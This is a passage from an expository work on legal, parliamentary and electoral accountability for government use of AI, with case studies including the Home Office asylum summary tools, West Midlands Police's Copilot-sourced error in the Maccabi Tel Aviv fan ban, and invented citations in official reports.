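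Sales thinks the duty of candour should apply before a claim begins, because claimants need to know how a system works to show that they have an arguable case. He also thinks judges should be more willing to hear expert evidence, which they already allow when someone alleges a serious technical error, and may have to let lawyers question the experts. He suggests that claimants could make more use of design documents and staff training manuals, which describe a system in plainer language than its code.

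Trade secrets need not stop a court from examining a system. Judges in commercial cases already use confidentiality rings, which allow only named lawyers and experts to see sensitive material. Reed's lawyer could learn how the score worked without passing the details to the supplier's competitors. Reed would have to find and pay an expert, though, and might never see the evidence herself.

Sales suggests that if there are signs of a wider fault, the department should have to explain how its system works, because it has the information. Judges already draw unfavourable conclusions when someone who could easily explain a matter chooses not to. Requiring an explanation could help Reed more than access to the code would. She would need only enough evidence to raise a serious doubt, such as several refusal letters that mention savings accounts nobody can find. The department would then have to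 explain those letters.

### One bad decision or a bad system

Reed can win by showing that the decision to refuse her was unlawful. She does not have to prove that the system treats anyone else badly. But if she wins on that basis, the department can correct her file and keep using the system.

She would face a stricter test if she challenged the system itself. In a 2021 case called *A*, the UK Supreme Court held that a policy is unlawful if it requires officials to act unlawfully in a significant and identifiable group of cases. An unacceptable risk of unfair results is not enough. If the department told staff to refuse every claim that scored above 80, whatever the evidence, the instruction could be unlawful. If it told them to check each file properly and they still got 2% of claims wrong, the instruction would probably be lawful, even though 2,000 people a year might lose money.

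Some writers would prefer courts to ask whether a system is unfair as a whole, as the Court of Appeal did in 2015 when it struck down a fast-track procedure for asylum appeals. Sales, who co-wrote the judgment in *A*, advises caution. He thinks judges are badly placed to do statistical analysis and should not take over running government departments. Those concerns are reasonable, but a statistical pattern may be the only visible sign of a fault in an AI system. As one solution, Sales has suggested that courts refer such cases to a commission of technical experts.

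Courts can also group similar cases. English judges could choose a few test cases from hundreds of claims about the same software. In the humanities case, McMahon let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, because DOGE had treated all the grants in much the same way. The government objected that the court would have to check whether each project really was DEI. She replied that this did not matter, since the label alone had been enough to mark a grant for cancellation. Automation helps claimants bring group cases because a system that applies one rule to everyone gives them a shared complaint, whereas hundreds of caseworkers might refuse people for hundreds of different reasons.

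### What a successful claimant gets

A court that finds a decision unlawful will usually *quash* it, which cancels its legal effect, and tell the department to decide again. The department may reach the same result if it does so lawfully. English judges must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same anyway. If Reed turned out to have £20,000 in a different account, for example, she might get no remedy even though the account in the model's output did not exist.

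The humanities grantees won a broader order. McMahon told the government to withdraw the cancellation letters and treat them as having no effect. The order did not require immediate payment, and grantees may have to bring claims for payment in a different court. The ruling came 13 months later, too late for some who had already taken unpaid leave for projects they could not finish.

Quashing is more disruptive when the same fault affects thousands of past decisions. Judges have sometimes declared that the law must be obeyed even if chaos results, but Sales observes that it is hard to find cases where they expected chaos and went ahead. He thinks courts may need to design orders that correct the injustice without scrapping an expensive system that generally works. Since 2022, judges in England and Wales have been able to delay a quashing order or limit it to future decisions. For example,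 a judge could give a department six months to repair its software. But if the system was wrongly refusing 500 people a month, it would wrongly refuse another 3,000 in that time unless the judge also required staff to check every refusal by hand.

### Why so few cases reach judgment

Tomlinson and McGurk report in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law* that the UK government's public register lists more than a hundred examples of AI and similar tools, but that very few disputes about them have reached a full decision in court. Many people never learn that a computer was involved. Those who do must apply for judicial review promptly, and within three months at the latest, which leaves very little time to find a lawyer and an expert and work out what a secret system did. Sales thinks judges should extend the deadline more readily in these cases.

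Someone who loses a benefit can usually also appeal to a tribunal, which is quicker than judicial review. The tribunal looks at the evidence again and can award the money. Judges normally expect people to use such an appeal before they ask for judicial review. An appeal is a much better option for Reed, who could show the tribunal her bank statements. But the tribunal would not need to examine the scoring tool, so the next claimant would learn nothing about the tool from her success.

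Strong cases may also end early because the government gives in. The Home Office used to use a tool that rated the risk of each visa application, partly by the applicant's nationality. Campaigners challenged the tool in court, and in 2020 the department dropped it before the hearing. The campaigners got what they wanted, but no judge ruled on whether the tool had been lawful, so other departments learned little about what they could do.

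This uncertainty is also bad for governments, which are coming to depend on systems that a single judgment could disrupt. Tomlinson and McGurk mention a case in which a department warned the court that losing could disrupt a significant part of its operations and cost a great deal.

The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, has agreed to look for a solution. It says creating a coherent legal framework for automated decisions could be called "the most significant current challenge in public law". Its project will consider whether Parliament should pass one general law for automated decisions by public bodies or make separate reforms in areas such as benefits and immigration. Tomlinson and McGurk expect the work to take several years and involve extensive consultation. Until it leads to a law, judges will have to develop the rules from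 the few cases that reach them.

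## Telling the public that AI was used

Ana Reed can challenge her score of 84 only if she knows there was one. Governments can disclose their use of AI in four ways, which inform different people:

- A *public register* tells anyone who looks it up which tools a department runs.
- A *notice* tells the person affected that AI played a part in their case.
- A *label* tells the readers of an official text that a model wrote some of it.
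- A *record of prompts and outputs* shows what an official asked a model and what came back.

All four provide information, which is the first stage of accountability. A notice also helps with the second stage, because someone who knows that a program summarised her file can ask to see the summary. Records matter most at the third stage, when a court or committee needs evidence of what an official did.

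### Public registers

Since February 2024 the UK government has required its departments to describe their algorithms on a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and publish the completed form online. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies this rule to tools that significantly influence decisions about members of the public or deal with the public directly, from the pilot stage onwards. It covers, for example, a tool that summarises people's submissions for officials who then make decisions. The policy excludes a civil servant's occasional use of a chatbot to summarise meetings, and most models that inform general policy. Reed's scoring tool would therefore need a published form, but a chatbot that helped an official draft advice on the savings limit probably would not.

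The register held 59 records in May 2025, according to Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). They covered tools as different as the Met Office's weather supercomputer and a program that gives people energy bill rebates without requiring them to apply. By April 2026 there were 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. The share of the government's tools this represents is unknown, because no single mechanism counts them all, as Murray (2026) told Parliament in *Government Departments*. A few months earlier, Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, had put the number of records at "over 36", which was true but well below the 59 that the Government Digital Service had reported in May.

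The requirement is a policy, not a law. Murray explained that a team asking for money to buy a tool must first commit to publishing a record. That is a good time to ask for a commitment, since the team wants the money. But the commitment is easy to forget once the money arrives, and *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* lets a public body comply by showing how it plans to publish. Outsiders can't easily complain about a missing record if they have never heard of the tool.

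American federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, although the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), tells agencies to include a use if they are unsure and forbids them to withhold one to avoid embarrassment. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies, 69% more than the year before. Agencies classed 445 of these as "high-impact", which means the agencies must report on testing, monitoring and appeals. The entries for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of this information.

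Some agencies added the missing information around 3 April 2026, their deadline for putting the safeguards in place. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the new fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. But five large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update when FedScoop checked for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

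Agencies can also escape the requirements by relabeling a use of AI. The Biden administration asked for details of systems that "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes, while the Trump administration asks only about those that are the "principal basis" for them. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded between the two years, nine of them in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. Reed's department would make the same argument about her score, since a caseworker signed the refusal.

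People discovered the downgrades because both years' lists were public, so an imperfect register is still worth having. But the inventories leave out the AI that DOGE deployed, so nobody could have learned from them that two young men were using ChatGPT to sort humanities grants.

### Notice to the person affected

A register entry describes a tool, but Reed cannot learn from it whether anyone used the tool on her claim. Canada's federal government addressed this in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019. A department must fill in a questionnaire that rates the system's likely impact from one to four, and publish the result. Before a decision, it must tell people in plain language that an automated system will help make it, and afterwards it must explain the decision. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The rules cover systems that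 assist officials as well as those that decide alone, which closes the gap that American agencies have been using. Their main weakness is that the department answers the questionnaire about its own system.

The EU's AI Act puts similar duties on public bodies that use "high-risk" systems, which include many systems for assessing benefits and asylum claims. These bodies must assess the systems' effects on people's fundamental rights and register their use in an EU database, although entries about policing, migration and asylum go in a section that the public cannot see. They must also tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them.

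Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people whom a decision seriously affects a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. EU data protection law already gave people a right to an explanation when a score more or less settled the outcome. The new right also covers decisions that an official made after using the AI's output. The hardest cases may be tools that only prepare material for an official. The Act exempts some "preparatory" tools from the high-risk category, and a supplier could argue that a tool that writes summaries is one of them.

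The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament and the member states have since backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as benefits and asylum.

A notice can comply with the rules and still be useless. If every letter from Reed's department ends with "we may use automated tools to process your claim", she learns nothing about how her own claim was handled. Suppose the department had instead written to her before the decision: "A computer program summarised your file for the caseworker. We enclose a copy. Please tell us within 14 days if anything in it is wrong." She would have spotted the invented savings account immediately, at almost no cost to the department.

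### The Home Office's asylum tools

The Home Office's two asylum tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Open Rights Group. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer, and the Asylum Policy Search tool answers officials' questions from the department's notes on conditions in claimants' countries. The search tool reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025, and the summary tool followed in April 2026.

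The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on pilots in 2024. Officials with the summary tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, and those with the search tool saved 37 minutes of research per case. Reviewers who examined a sample of decisions found about the same quality with and without the tools.

This last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because technical specialists had checked every summary and removed the faulty 9% before officials used the rest. The often-quoted finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries is also weaker than it looks, because it represents about six of only 26 survey respondents. A more useful complaint was that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot simple. The evaluation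 recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout and monitoring the tools closely afterwards.

Most of what the public knows about the AI asylum tools in use at the Home Office comes from Open Rights Group, which wants the department to suspend them. Two MPs helped by putting 11 written questions to ministers. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the department's own figures. Home Office experts checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed the first review. The experts reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 of those failed, or 15% of the whole sample.

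Open Rights Group contrasts these figures with the 9% in the pilot, but the tests were different. According to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a summary fails if the expert finds it unhelpful as an introduction to the case or gives it a low score for consistency. Experts also score whether it covers the most important facts, but a low score for that cannot make it fail. Suppose a woman said in her interview that the police had sent her back to her violent husband. A summary that left out this fact, the strongest part of her claim, could still be consistent with the transcript and pass. The pilot counted missing information as an error.

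The 203 summaries are about 0.3% of the roughly 70,000 cases that Open Rights Group estimates the department handled in those four months. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Even at that small share, a random sample of 203 is large enough to estimate the tool's error rate to within about five percentage points, but checking so few summaries does almost nothing to protect individual claimants. If there were 70,000 summaries and 15% were unfit for use, more than 10,000 case files contained a bad summary, and the checks found 30 of them.

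The department's main defence is that the tools do not decide anything. Norris (2026), then the minister responsible, told Parliament in *Asylum* that officials must read all the evidence before deciding, and that regular quality checks assess whether they have considered every document. If officials always do this, an omission in the summary matters much less. But the 23 minutes that the tool saves come from reviewing transcripts. Officials may be reading faster because they already know the outline, reading less, or both, and the evaluation does not separate the two. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers do not have to check the output against the original.

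Claimants are in a good position to notice an omission, but Norris replied that the Home Office gives them no details of its processes or tools and that AI "has not changed" this. That treats the model like any other office software. Yet Illingworth points out that claimants may correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary of it. The Moroccan woman whose refusal relied on a policy note that nobody could find had no way to tell from the letter whether AI had produced the reference. A legal opinion described in Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* concluded that failing to inform applicants probably breaks the law. The campaigners commissioned the opinion, and its weight depends on its arguments until a court considers them.

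Neither tool appears in the UK register. Illingworth quotes the Home Office's explanation that development began before the standard became mandatory and that records "are being completed retrospectively". This is a poor excuse, because the government made the standard mandatory in February 2024, put the Home Office in the first group of departments to comply, and applied the rule to pilots. The first asylum pilot began in May 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, departments had by the end of 2025 published records for every relevant tool they had identified by March of that year. Both pilots were over by then, so it seems that either nobody had identified the asylum tools or the statement was wrong. The courts service, the Crown Prosecution Service and the schools inspectorate have all registered tools that summarise documents.

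The department has also refused to release the prompt that tells the model how to summarise an interview. Its replies on simpler matters have been confusing. On 28 April 2026, Norris said in one answer that the summary tool was not yet operational and in another that it had gone live the day before. Earlier that month, he had assured Parliament that experts were still testing the search tool, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that their testing had stopped. Norris also promised to publish assessments of the tools' effects on equality once the summary tool was fully in use.

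None of this proves that the tools have led to a wrong asylum decision, but it does show how much work it takes to get information that a department does not volunteer. Two MPs and a campaign group spent six months on questions that the department could largely have answered with a register entry and a paragraph in each claimant's letter. Open Rights Group's October release, *New report* (2026), adds that officials dealing with immigration routinely cite national security when they refuse freedom of information requests or redact the answers. National security may justify hiding how a border system detects smugglers, but it is hard to see how it could justify hiding from a claimant that a program summarised her interview.

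### Labels and the cost of honesty

A label on an official text is the simplest form of disclosure and probably the least informative. "Produced with the help of AI" could mean that a model corrected the punctuation or that it wrote every word. Readers can't tell which, so they don't know what to question.

The AI Act has its own labelling rule, which began to apply in August 2026. Anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI was used. The rule does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Governments will nearly always be able to claim this exception, since an official usually signs off a publication. The rule also does not cover Reed's letter, because the department sends it to her rather than publishing it.

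Officials also have a good reason not to disclose AI use voluntarily. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which people judged professors, managers, analysts, investment funds and others. People consistently trusted those who disclosed that they had used AI less than those who did not. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory removed the effect, and trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use. The researchers think people see using AI as a less legitimate way to do the job.

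These findings give officials a reason to hide their use of AI. Suppose an official expects to lose 10 points of public trust if she discloses it and 20 if a journalist discovers it. If she cares only about trust, she will do better by keeping quiet unless the chance of discovery is above 50%. That chance is surely far lower for a paragraph in a routine letter. The council staff who secretly used ChatGPT may have made a similar calculation about their employers. A rule that requires labels will therefore achieve little unless somebody occasionally checks that officials follow it.

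The experiments were not about government departments, and people may judge a benefits office differently from a professor. Research on public decisions suggests that the content of the disclosure matters. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested reactions to algorithms used for visa applications and suspected welfare fraud in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023). Explaining the decision increased people's trust more than making the algorithm open to inspection. A department that tells Reed which facts counted against her might lose less trust than one that only says it used a computer.

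Disclosure should not be judged by whether it makes people more trusting. If 15% of a tool's summaries are unfit for use, claimants are right to trust them less.

### The technology secretary's chatbot

Records of prompts and outputs are the most revealing form of disclosure because officials write the prompts for their work, not for an audience. In March 2025 *New Scientist* published some of the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, after obtaining it under the Freedom of Information Act. His department refused the magazine's first request because it covered personal as well as official use, then agreed to a narrower one.

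Kyle had asked ChatGPT why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. He had also asked which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience, and what "antimatter", "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. The department said that ChatGPT did not replace the advice he received from officials. Nothing in the exchanges was improper, and looking up unfamiliar terms is part of a minister's job. But the question about small businesses concerned his own policy area. If he had later announced a plan that followed ChatGPT's list of causes, Parliament could have compared the two and asked what other evidence he had.

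This kind of disclosure fails if there is no record. An official can use a personal account or delete a conversation, and the department may never know. The person who decides which conversations count as official works for the minister. In the lawsuit over the humanities grants, the prompts emerged only because a judge ordered the government to search properly, and few people who request records can get such an order.

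A more principled objection is that open records will inhibit frank advice. Ministers and officials need to be able to test bad ideas in private. If every prompt might appear in a newspaper, they may stop asking basic questions or ask them on their own phones, which would leave the public with less information than before. To protect such discussions, British law already lets departments withhold information about policy they are still developing, unless the public interest favours releasing it.

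The objection has some force for prompts like Kyle's, but it is easy to exaggerate. According to *Section 35*, guidance from the ICO, which enforces the Act, tribunals have found one version weak, namely that answering a single request will lead to routine disclosure of similar information. A department could also protect candour by keeping conversations for a fixed period and releasing them only after it has announced the policy, or to auditors in confidence. Most importantly, the record should exist when somebody has a good reason to ask for it.

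The objection hardly applies to the Home Office's summary prompt, which is a standing instruction and not a record of someone thinking aloud. It shapes what officials read about every claimant, so it resembles the department's published guidance on conducting asylum interviews. Claimants might try to exploit a published prompt by stressing whatever it tells the model to pick out, but they could do the same with the interview guidance.

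### Which uses are worth disclosing

Another objection is that officials now use AI for so many things that people would learn nothing if every use were disclosed. OMB accounts for this in the American inventories by letting agencies report 20 common uses collectively, by certifying that they occur somewhere in the agency. The list includes unlocking a phone with a face, planning a travel route and booking a hotel, and nobody would benefit from a separate entry for each.

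The same list includes writing first drafts of briefings, summarising long reports, and transcribing or summarising an online interview. These uses can be trivial or decisive, depending on the office. A summary of a staff meeting affects only the people who attended, while a summary of an asylum interview may affect whether someone is sent back to a country where they will be killed. Agencies must still report high-impact uses separately, but an official can nearly always say that a summary was not the principal basis for the decision. An American agency with a tool like the Home Office's might therefore argue that ticking a box was enough.

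The UK's rule is better because it depends on how a tool affects decisions about people, so it treats a summary of someone's application differently from a summary of a meeting. Departments could apply the same idea to notices and labels by asking whether an undetected mistake in the output could change what happens to a particular person. They would then need to mention the model that summarised Reed's file, even if it took four seconds and the caseworker thought of it as a typing aid, but not a model that corrected the spelling in her letter.

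## How legislatures find out and what they can do

Members of a legislature can demand information from a department without waiting for it to publish a register entry or label a document. Their methods range from written questions that take minutes to draft to inquiries that take years. An old difficulty with all of these methods is that a witness may repeat a colleague's mistake in good faith, and the legislature can't then condemn the witness for lying. AI makes this worse because senior officials often don't know that someone in their organisation used it.

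### From a written question to a new law

The simplest tool is a *written question*, in which a legislator asks a minister for a fact, such as what a system cost or how many caseworkers use it. The answer goes on the public record. Written questions helped to reveal how the Home Office checks its asylum tools. But the wording matters. A minister asked whether AI decides housing benefit claims could truthfully say no, even though AI scored Ana Reed's claim and summarised her file. Ministers can also reply that the department does not hold the information centrally, which is often true of software that officials choose for themselves.

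In a *committee hearing*, members can follow up. If an official says that staff check every summary, members can ask how long each check takes. Witnesses also risk more if they mislead members. In August 2026, New Zealand's business ministry accepted a parliamentary committee's finding that it had deliberately misled Parliament, in a matter with no known connection to AI (MBIE, 2026). That charge does not apply to a witness who was honestly mistaken. Committees usually hear from the most senior people, who are the least likely to have typed the prompt, and "I am advised that we did not use AI" can be true even when the advice was wrong.

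*Audit offices* examine records and systems directly, so they depend less on what officials know. The UK's National Audit Office reports to Parliament and has a legal right to see departments' documents, though it may not question the merits of a minister's policy. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. But auditors cannot examine records that nobody kept, and they are unlikely to find out that one employee used a chatbot in a browser.

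An *inquiry* focuses on a single failure and can question everyone involved, including junior staff. Witnesses may say they don't remember, but investigators can compare their answers with emails and what colleagues said, as the Royal Commission on Robodebt did. In the UK and Australia, the government usually decides whether to hold a major public inquiry, so a parliament may have to press for one.

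Legislatures also control spending, so they could, for instance, refuse to fund a second year of a scoring tool until the department publishes its error rate. This works best for large, separate purchases, and a free chatbot does not appear in the budget at all. According to the UK government's factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), chief officers in England and Wales have paid for most of their AI out of their forces' core funding, and the Home Office has added over £50 million in grants since the 2024 election. An MP who votes on the total for policing cannot tell from it which forces are buying which AI tools.

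Finally, a legislature can change the law. It can ban a use of AI, give someone the power to dismiss those responsible for a failure, or require officials to record when they use a model. A duty to keep records helps when a witness doesn't know whether a model was used, because the missing record is itself a breach. But legislators need to know what is going wrong before they can write a useful law, so they still depend on the other tools.

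### The football match that never took place

Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October a safety advisory group convened by the city council accepted West Midlands Police's recommendation to ban Maccabi's supporters. The prime minister objected, and the group met again on 24 October to reconsider. In a written report, the force told the group that Maccabi had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham, but no such match had taken place. The group kept the ban.

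The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee does not usually examine a police force's operational decisions, but it wrote to the chief constable, Craig Guildford, to ask what the ban was based on. The force's reply left out the full risk assessment, so the committee called him to give evidence. The committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) describes what he said. On 1 December he put the West Ham reference down to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told MPs that the force did not use AI and that someone had found the match through Google. Six days later he wrote to correct this, saying the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He apologised and said he had honestly believed what his staff told him.

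The committee accepted that he had not misled it on purpose. Nobody had authorised the use of Copilot, and staff had not told him about it at first. But other people in the force knew by 6 January, and MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out before he returned.

MPs had asked the right question twice and received a false answer both times. The home secretary had asked the chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke, to examine the force's evidence, and his inspectors got the correct answer because they also spoke to people closer to the work. They carried out 20 interviews and collected about 200 documents. Guildford told them too that the force had not used AI, but another interviewee said plainly that the match came from Copilot, as *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety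 advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reported on 14 January. Guildford said he had learned the truth while the force was responding to this inspection. The committee might have found out sooner if it had asked who told him about the Google search, and then called that person or requested the search history.

The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons the same day that she no longer had confidence in Guildford. She could not dismiss him, because Parliament had taken that power away from home secretaries in 2011 and left it with elected police and crime commissioners. The opposition argued that another section of the law allowed her to order the commissioner to act, but Mahmood replied in *West Midlands Police* that a court would not read it that way. The commissioner had seen the force's information about earlier disorder involving Maccabi fans in November, and the committee noted that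 he raised no concerns.

Guildford retired on 16 January, blaming a "political and media frenzy", according to Jacques (2026) in *West Midlands Police chief constable retires amid criticism*. Nobody had formally removed him. The Campaign Against Antisemitism's *Home Affairs Select Committee releases report on Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) suggests he might still be in his post if the committee had not called him to testify. This is plausible because the hearings put his denials on the record, but he left only after Cooke's letter and Mahmood's statement, either of which might have been enough to make him leave.

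Mahmood promised a law to restore home secretaries' power to dismiss chief constables. Fox, a lecturer in police studies, objects that chief constables should not have to fear upsetting the home secretary. This objection is strong when the dispute is about how to police a protest, but weaker when a chief constable has given Parliament false information, because checking a fact does not require political judgement. Mahmood also supported a legal duty of candour for all public officials. This duty would help most if it required officials to search for the answer, since Guildford could have volunteered everything he knew and still been wrong.

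Other forms of scrutiny produced less. An MP asked in a written question what Guildford's letter meant for government policy, and the minister's reply, *Craig Guildford* (Jones, 2026), mostly restated reports that were already public. Ministers also depended on the force for their facts. The policing minister wrote to Guildford asking him to clarify whom his officers had consulted (Home Office, *Policing Minister to CC Craig Guildford*). The force's internal auditors, who do not work for Parliament, did no work of their own on the incident. Their *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26* (Joyce, 2026) took account of the outside reviews and still gave "reasonable assurance" that the force's controls were generally working.

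In August 2026, after Guildford had retired, the Independent Office for Police Conduct announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. According to IOPC (2026), Guildford may have failed to make sure that the report received proper scrutiny. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. But because it covers more than the person who allegedly ran the searches, that person is less likely to become a moral crumple zone for everyone who approved the report.

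### How much the AI error mattered

The hallucinated match cannot have caused the original decision to ban the fans, because the group imposed the ban on 16 October and the match appeared in the report for the meeting on 24 October. At most, it helped to keep the ban in place.

Copilot may have had more influence through claims about Amsterdam, where serious disorder surrounded Maccabi's match against Ajax in November 2024. The force's view of those events turned it against admitting away fans. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October and traced only one, the West Ham match, to Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query. A letter that the force sent to the safety group on 10 October, six days before the ban, already contained some AI-generated material.

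Even so, the police seem to have made up their minds before they had Copilot's answers, which gave the force more support for a recommendation it was already making. Officers began to change their position after a video call with Dutch police on 1 October, and on 8 October the commander asked the safety group to review whether away fans should attend. The group's chair then asked for a clearer rationale, and the letter of 10 October was the reply.

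People made many of the other mistakes. The force wrote in its report that 5,000 police officers had been deployed in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a different match, in Paris. Guildford called the figure a "professional assumption". The officer who spoke to the Dutch police threw away his handwritten notes, so nobody can establish exactly what they told him. The force consulted local Jewish representatives only after it had recommended the ban, and it did not ask police in other countries about Maccabi's more recent matches there. It also did not put all the material in its report through its own intelligence unit.

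Cooke concluded that the force had suffered from confirmation bias, giving too much weight to evidence for what it already believed. The force's report claimed, for example, that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. Official Dutch reports, which the force had assessed, described a Maccabi fan ending up in a canal, apparently put there by a pro-Palestinian group. Officers could have used those reports to correct the claim, whether it came from Copilot or a person.

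If nobody had used Copilot, the force would probably still have recommended the ban, with somewhat less evidence. The AI error did its clearest damage afterwards, when it led a chief constable to give Parliament false answers. The inspectorate's final report covers both problems. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate recommends strict checks on AI-assisted intelligence and wants members of safety groups to declare when they have used AI. It also calls for better training and stronger guidance on managing critical incidents, which would be needed even if police forces banned AI.

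### Who answered for invented sources

Other governments have published documents that cited sources nobody could find, and they responded very differently.

In May 2025 the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" commission, chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, released a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that several of the studies it cited did not exist, and other reporters noticed traces of ChatGPT in its web links. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government corrected the citations but stood by the report's substance. The administration answered mainly to journalists, who could embarrass it but could not make it say who had written the report or how.

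Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Chris Rudge, an academic, found invented references in Deloitte's report and a made-up quotation from a court case about Robodebt. In October 2025 the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. The department said the recommendations had not changed. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its contract, which was worth about A$440,000. As a customer, the department could demand money back, which parliamentary committees can rarely do.

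In April 2026 South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for public comment. The news outlet News24 checked its 67 academic citations and found that at least six were false, and editors of the journals confirmed that they had never published the articles, according to The Next Web. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole draft, saying the problem was "not a mere technical issue" in a statement quoted in allAfrica's *South Africa*. *Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that he also asked to explain the events to Parliament's communications committee once his department had investigated them.

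Malatsi appeared before the committee on 26 May and admitted that his department had discovered the false citations only after the press reported them, iAfrica says. He and his officials took full responsibility for the lack of "robust oversight", according to ITWeb. The department had suspended two officials and planned new internal controls on AI, as Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports. The committee was not satisfied with the explanation. The department does not expect to publish a new draft for comment until January 2027.

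This was a much better response than the White House's. Malatsi told Parliament what had happened, withdrew the document and faced questions in person. But the people suspended were officials, and the committee had to rely largely on the department's investigation of itself.

South Africa's Department of Home Affairs then found apparent hallucinations in the references to a white paper on immigration that Cabinet had already approved. In *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, the department announced that it had suspended two senior officials. iAfrica reports that the department also hired a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since ChatGPT was released. It withdrew only the reference list, because an initial review suggested that someone had added the references afterwards and that the text did not cite them. That may be a fair defence of the text, but Parliament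 could reasonably ask what evidence the policy rests on.

### Bad advice without a false sentence

Invented sources are easy to expose. A football fan can look up West Ham's fixtures, and a journal's editor can confirm whether an article exists. A committee can then read out the false sentence and ask the witness to account for it.

Poor advice can be much harder to detect. If Copilot had left out every peaceful match and listed three real ones at which Maccabi supporters caused trouble, each sentence would have been true. MPs might still have noticed the omission, because football matches are public events and the club's supporters had good reason to mention the peaceful ones.

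Few people would do the same for an internal paper on the savings limit for housing benefit. If the model that drafted it left out the best option and nobody in the department had thought of it, officials could truthfully tell a committee that they had checked the sources and compared the alternatives in the paper, but they could not tell it about the missing option.

The committee could ask outside experts to answer the same question independently, then ask officials to explain any differences. That might well reveal the missing option, but it would take weeks. The committee would also have to choose which of the department's hundreds of papers to test without any sign of which were bad.

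## Whether voters can still punish bad decisions

Voters can remove a whole government without proving that anybody broke a rule, which makes the *electoral sanction* the most powerful one in a democracy. But they can't call witnesses or demand documents, so most of what they know about a failed decision comes from journalists, courts and committees.

Voters therefore fit Bovens's definition of a forum awkwardly, because they pass judgment but have little chance to ask questions. The simpler definition in Fearon's *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999) suits them better. It requires only that one person has a duty to act for another, and that the second can reward or punish the first for how she does it.

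### Punishing the past or choosing for the future

Elections might control politicians in two ways. Voters may punish poor results, which gives incumbents a reason to work hard. Or they may treat results as evidence of who is competent and honest, and choose the better candidate.

Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, built a mathematical model of punishment alone. Every politician in it has the same abilities and the same wish to stay in office, so voters gain nothing by choosing between them. In its simplest version there is one voter, and each term goes like this:

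1. The voter sets a standard for re-election.
2. The politician finds out how favourable circumstances are, then decides how much effort to make. Effort is costly to her.
3. The result is her effort multiplied by the circumstances. The voter sees the result but neither of the two things that produced it.
4. The voter re-elects her if the result meets the standard.

Suppose the standard is 12. If circumstances are 6, the politician needs an effort of only 2. If circumstances are 2, she needs an effort of 6, and may decide that another term isn't worth it and do nothing. A very high standard makes her give up too often, while a very low one lets her get by with little effort.

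Ferejohn thought the voter should keep the same standard every term. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also called *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found an error in his mathematics. The voter does better by starting strict and becoming more lenient, because the prospect of easier terms later makes office more valuable, so the politician works harder now to keep it. In their worked example, the politician's chance of re-election starts at 50% and rises towards about 68%.

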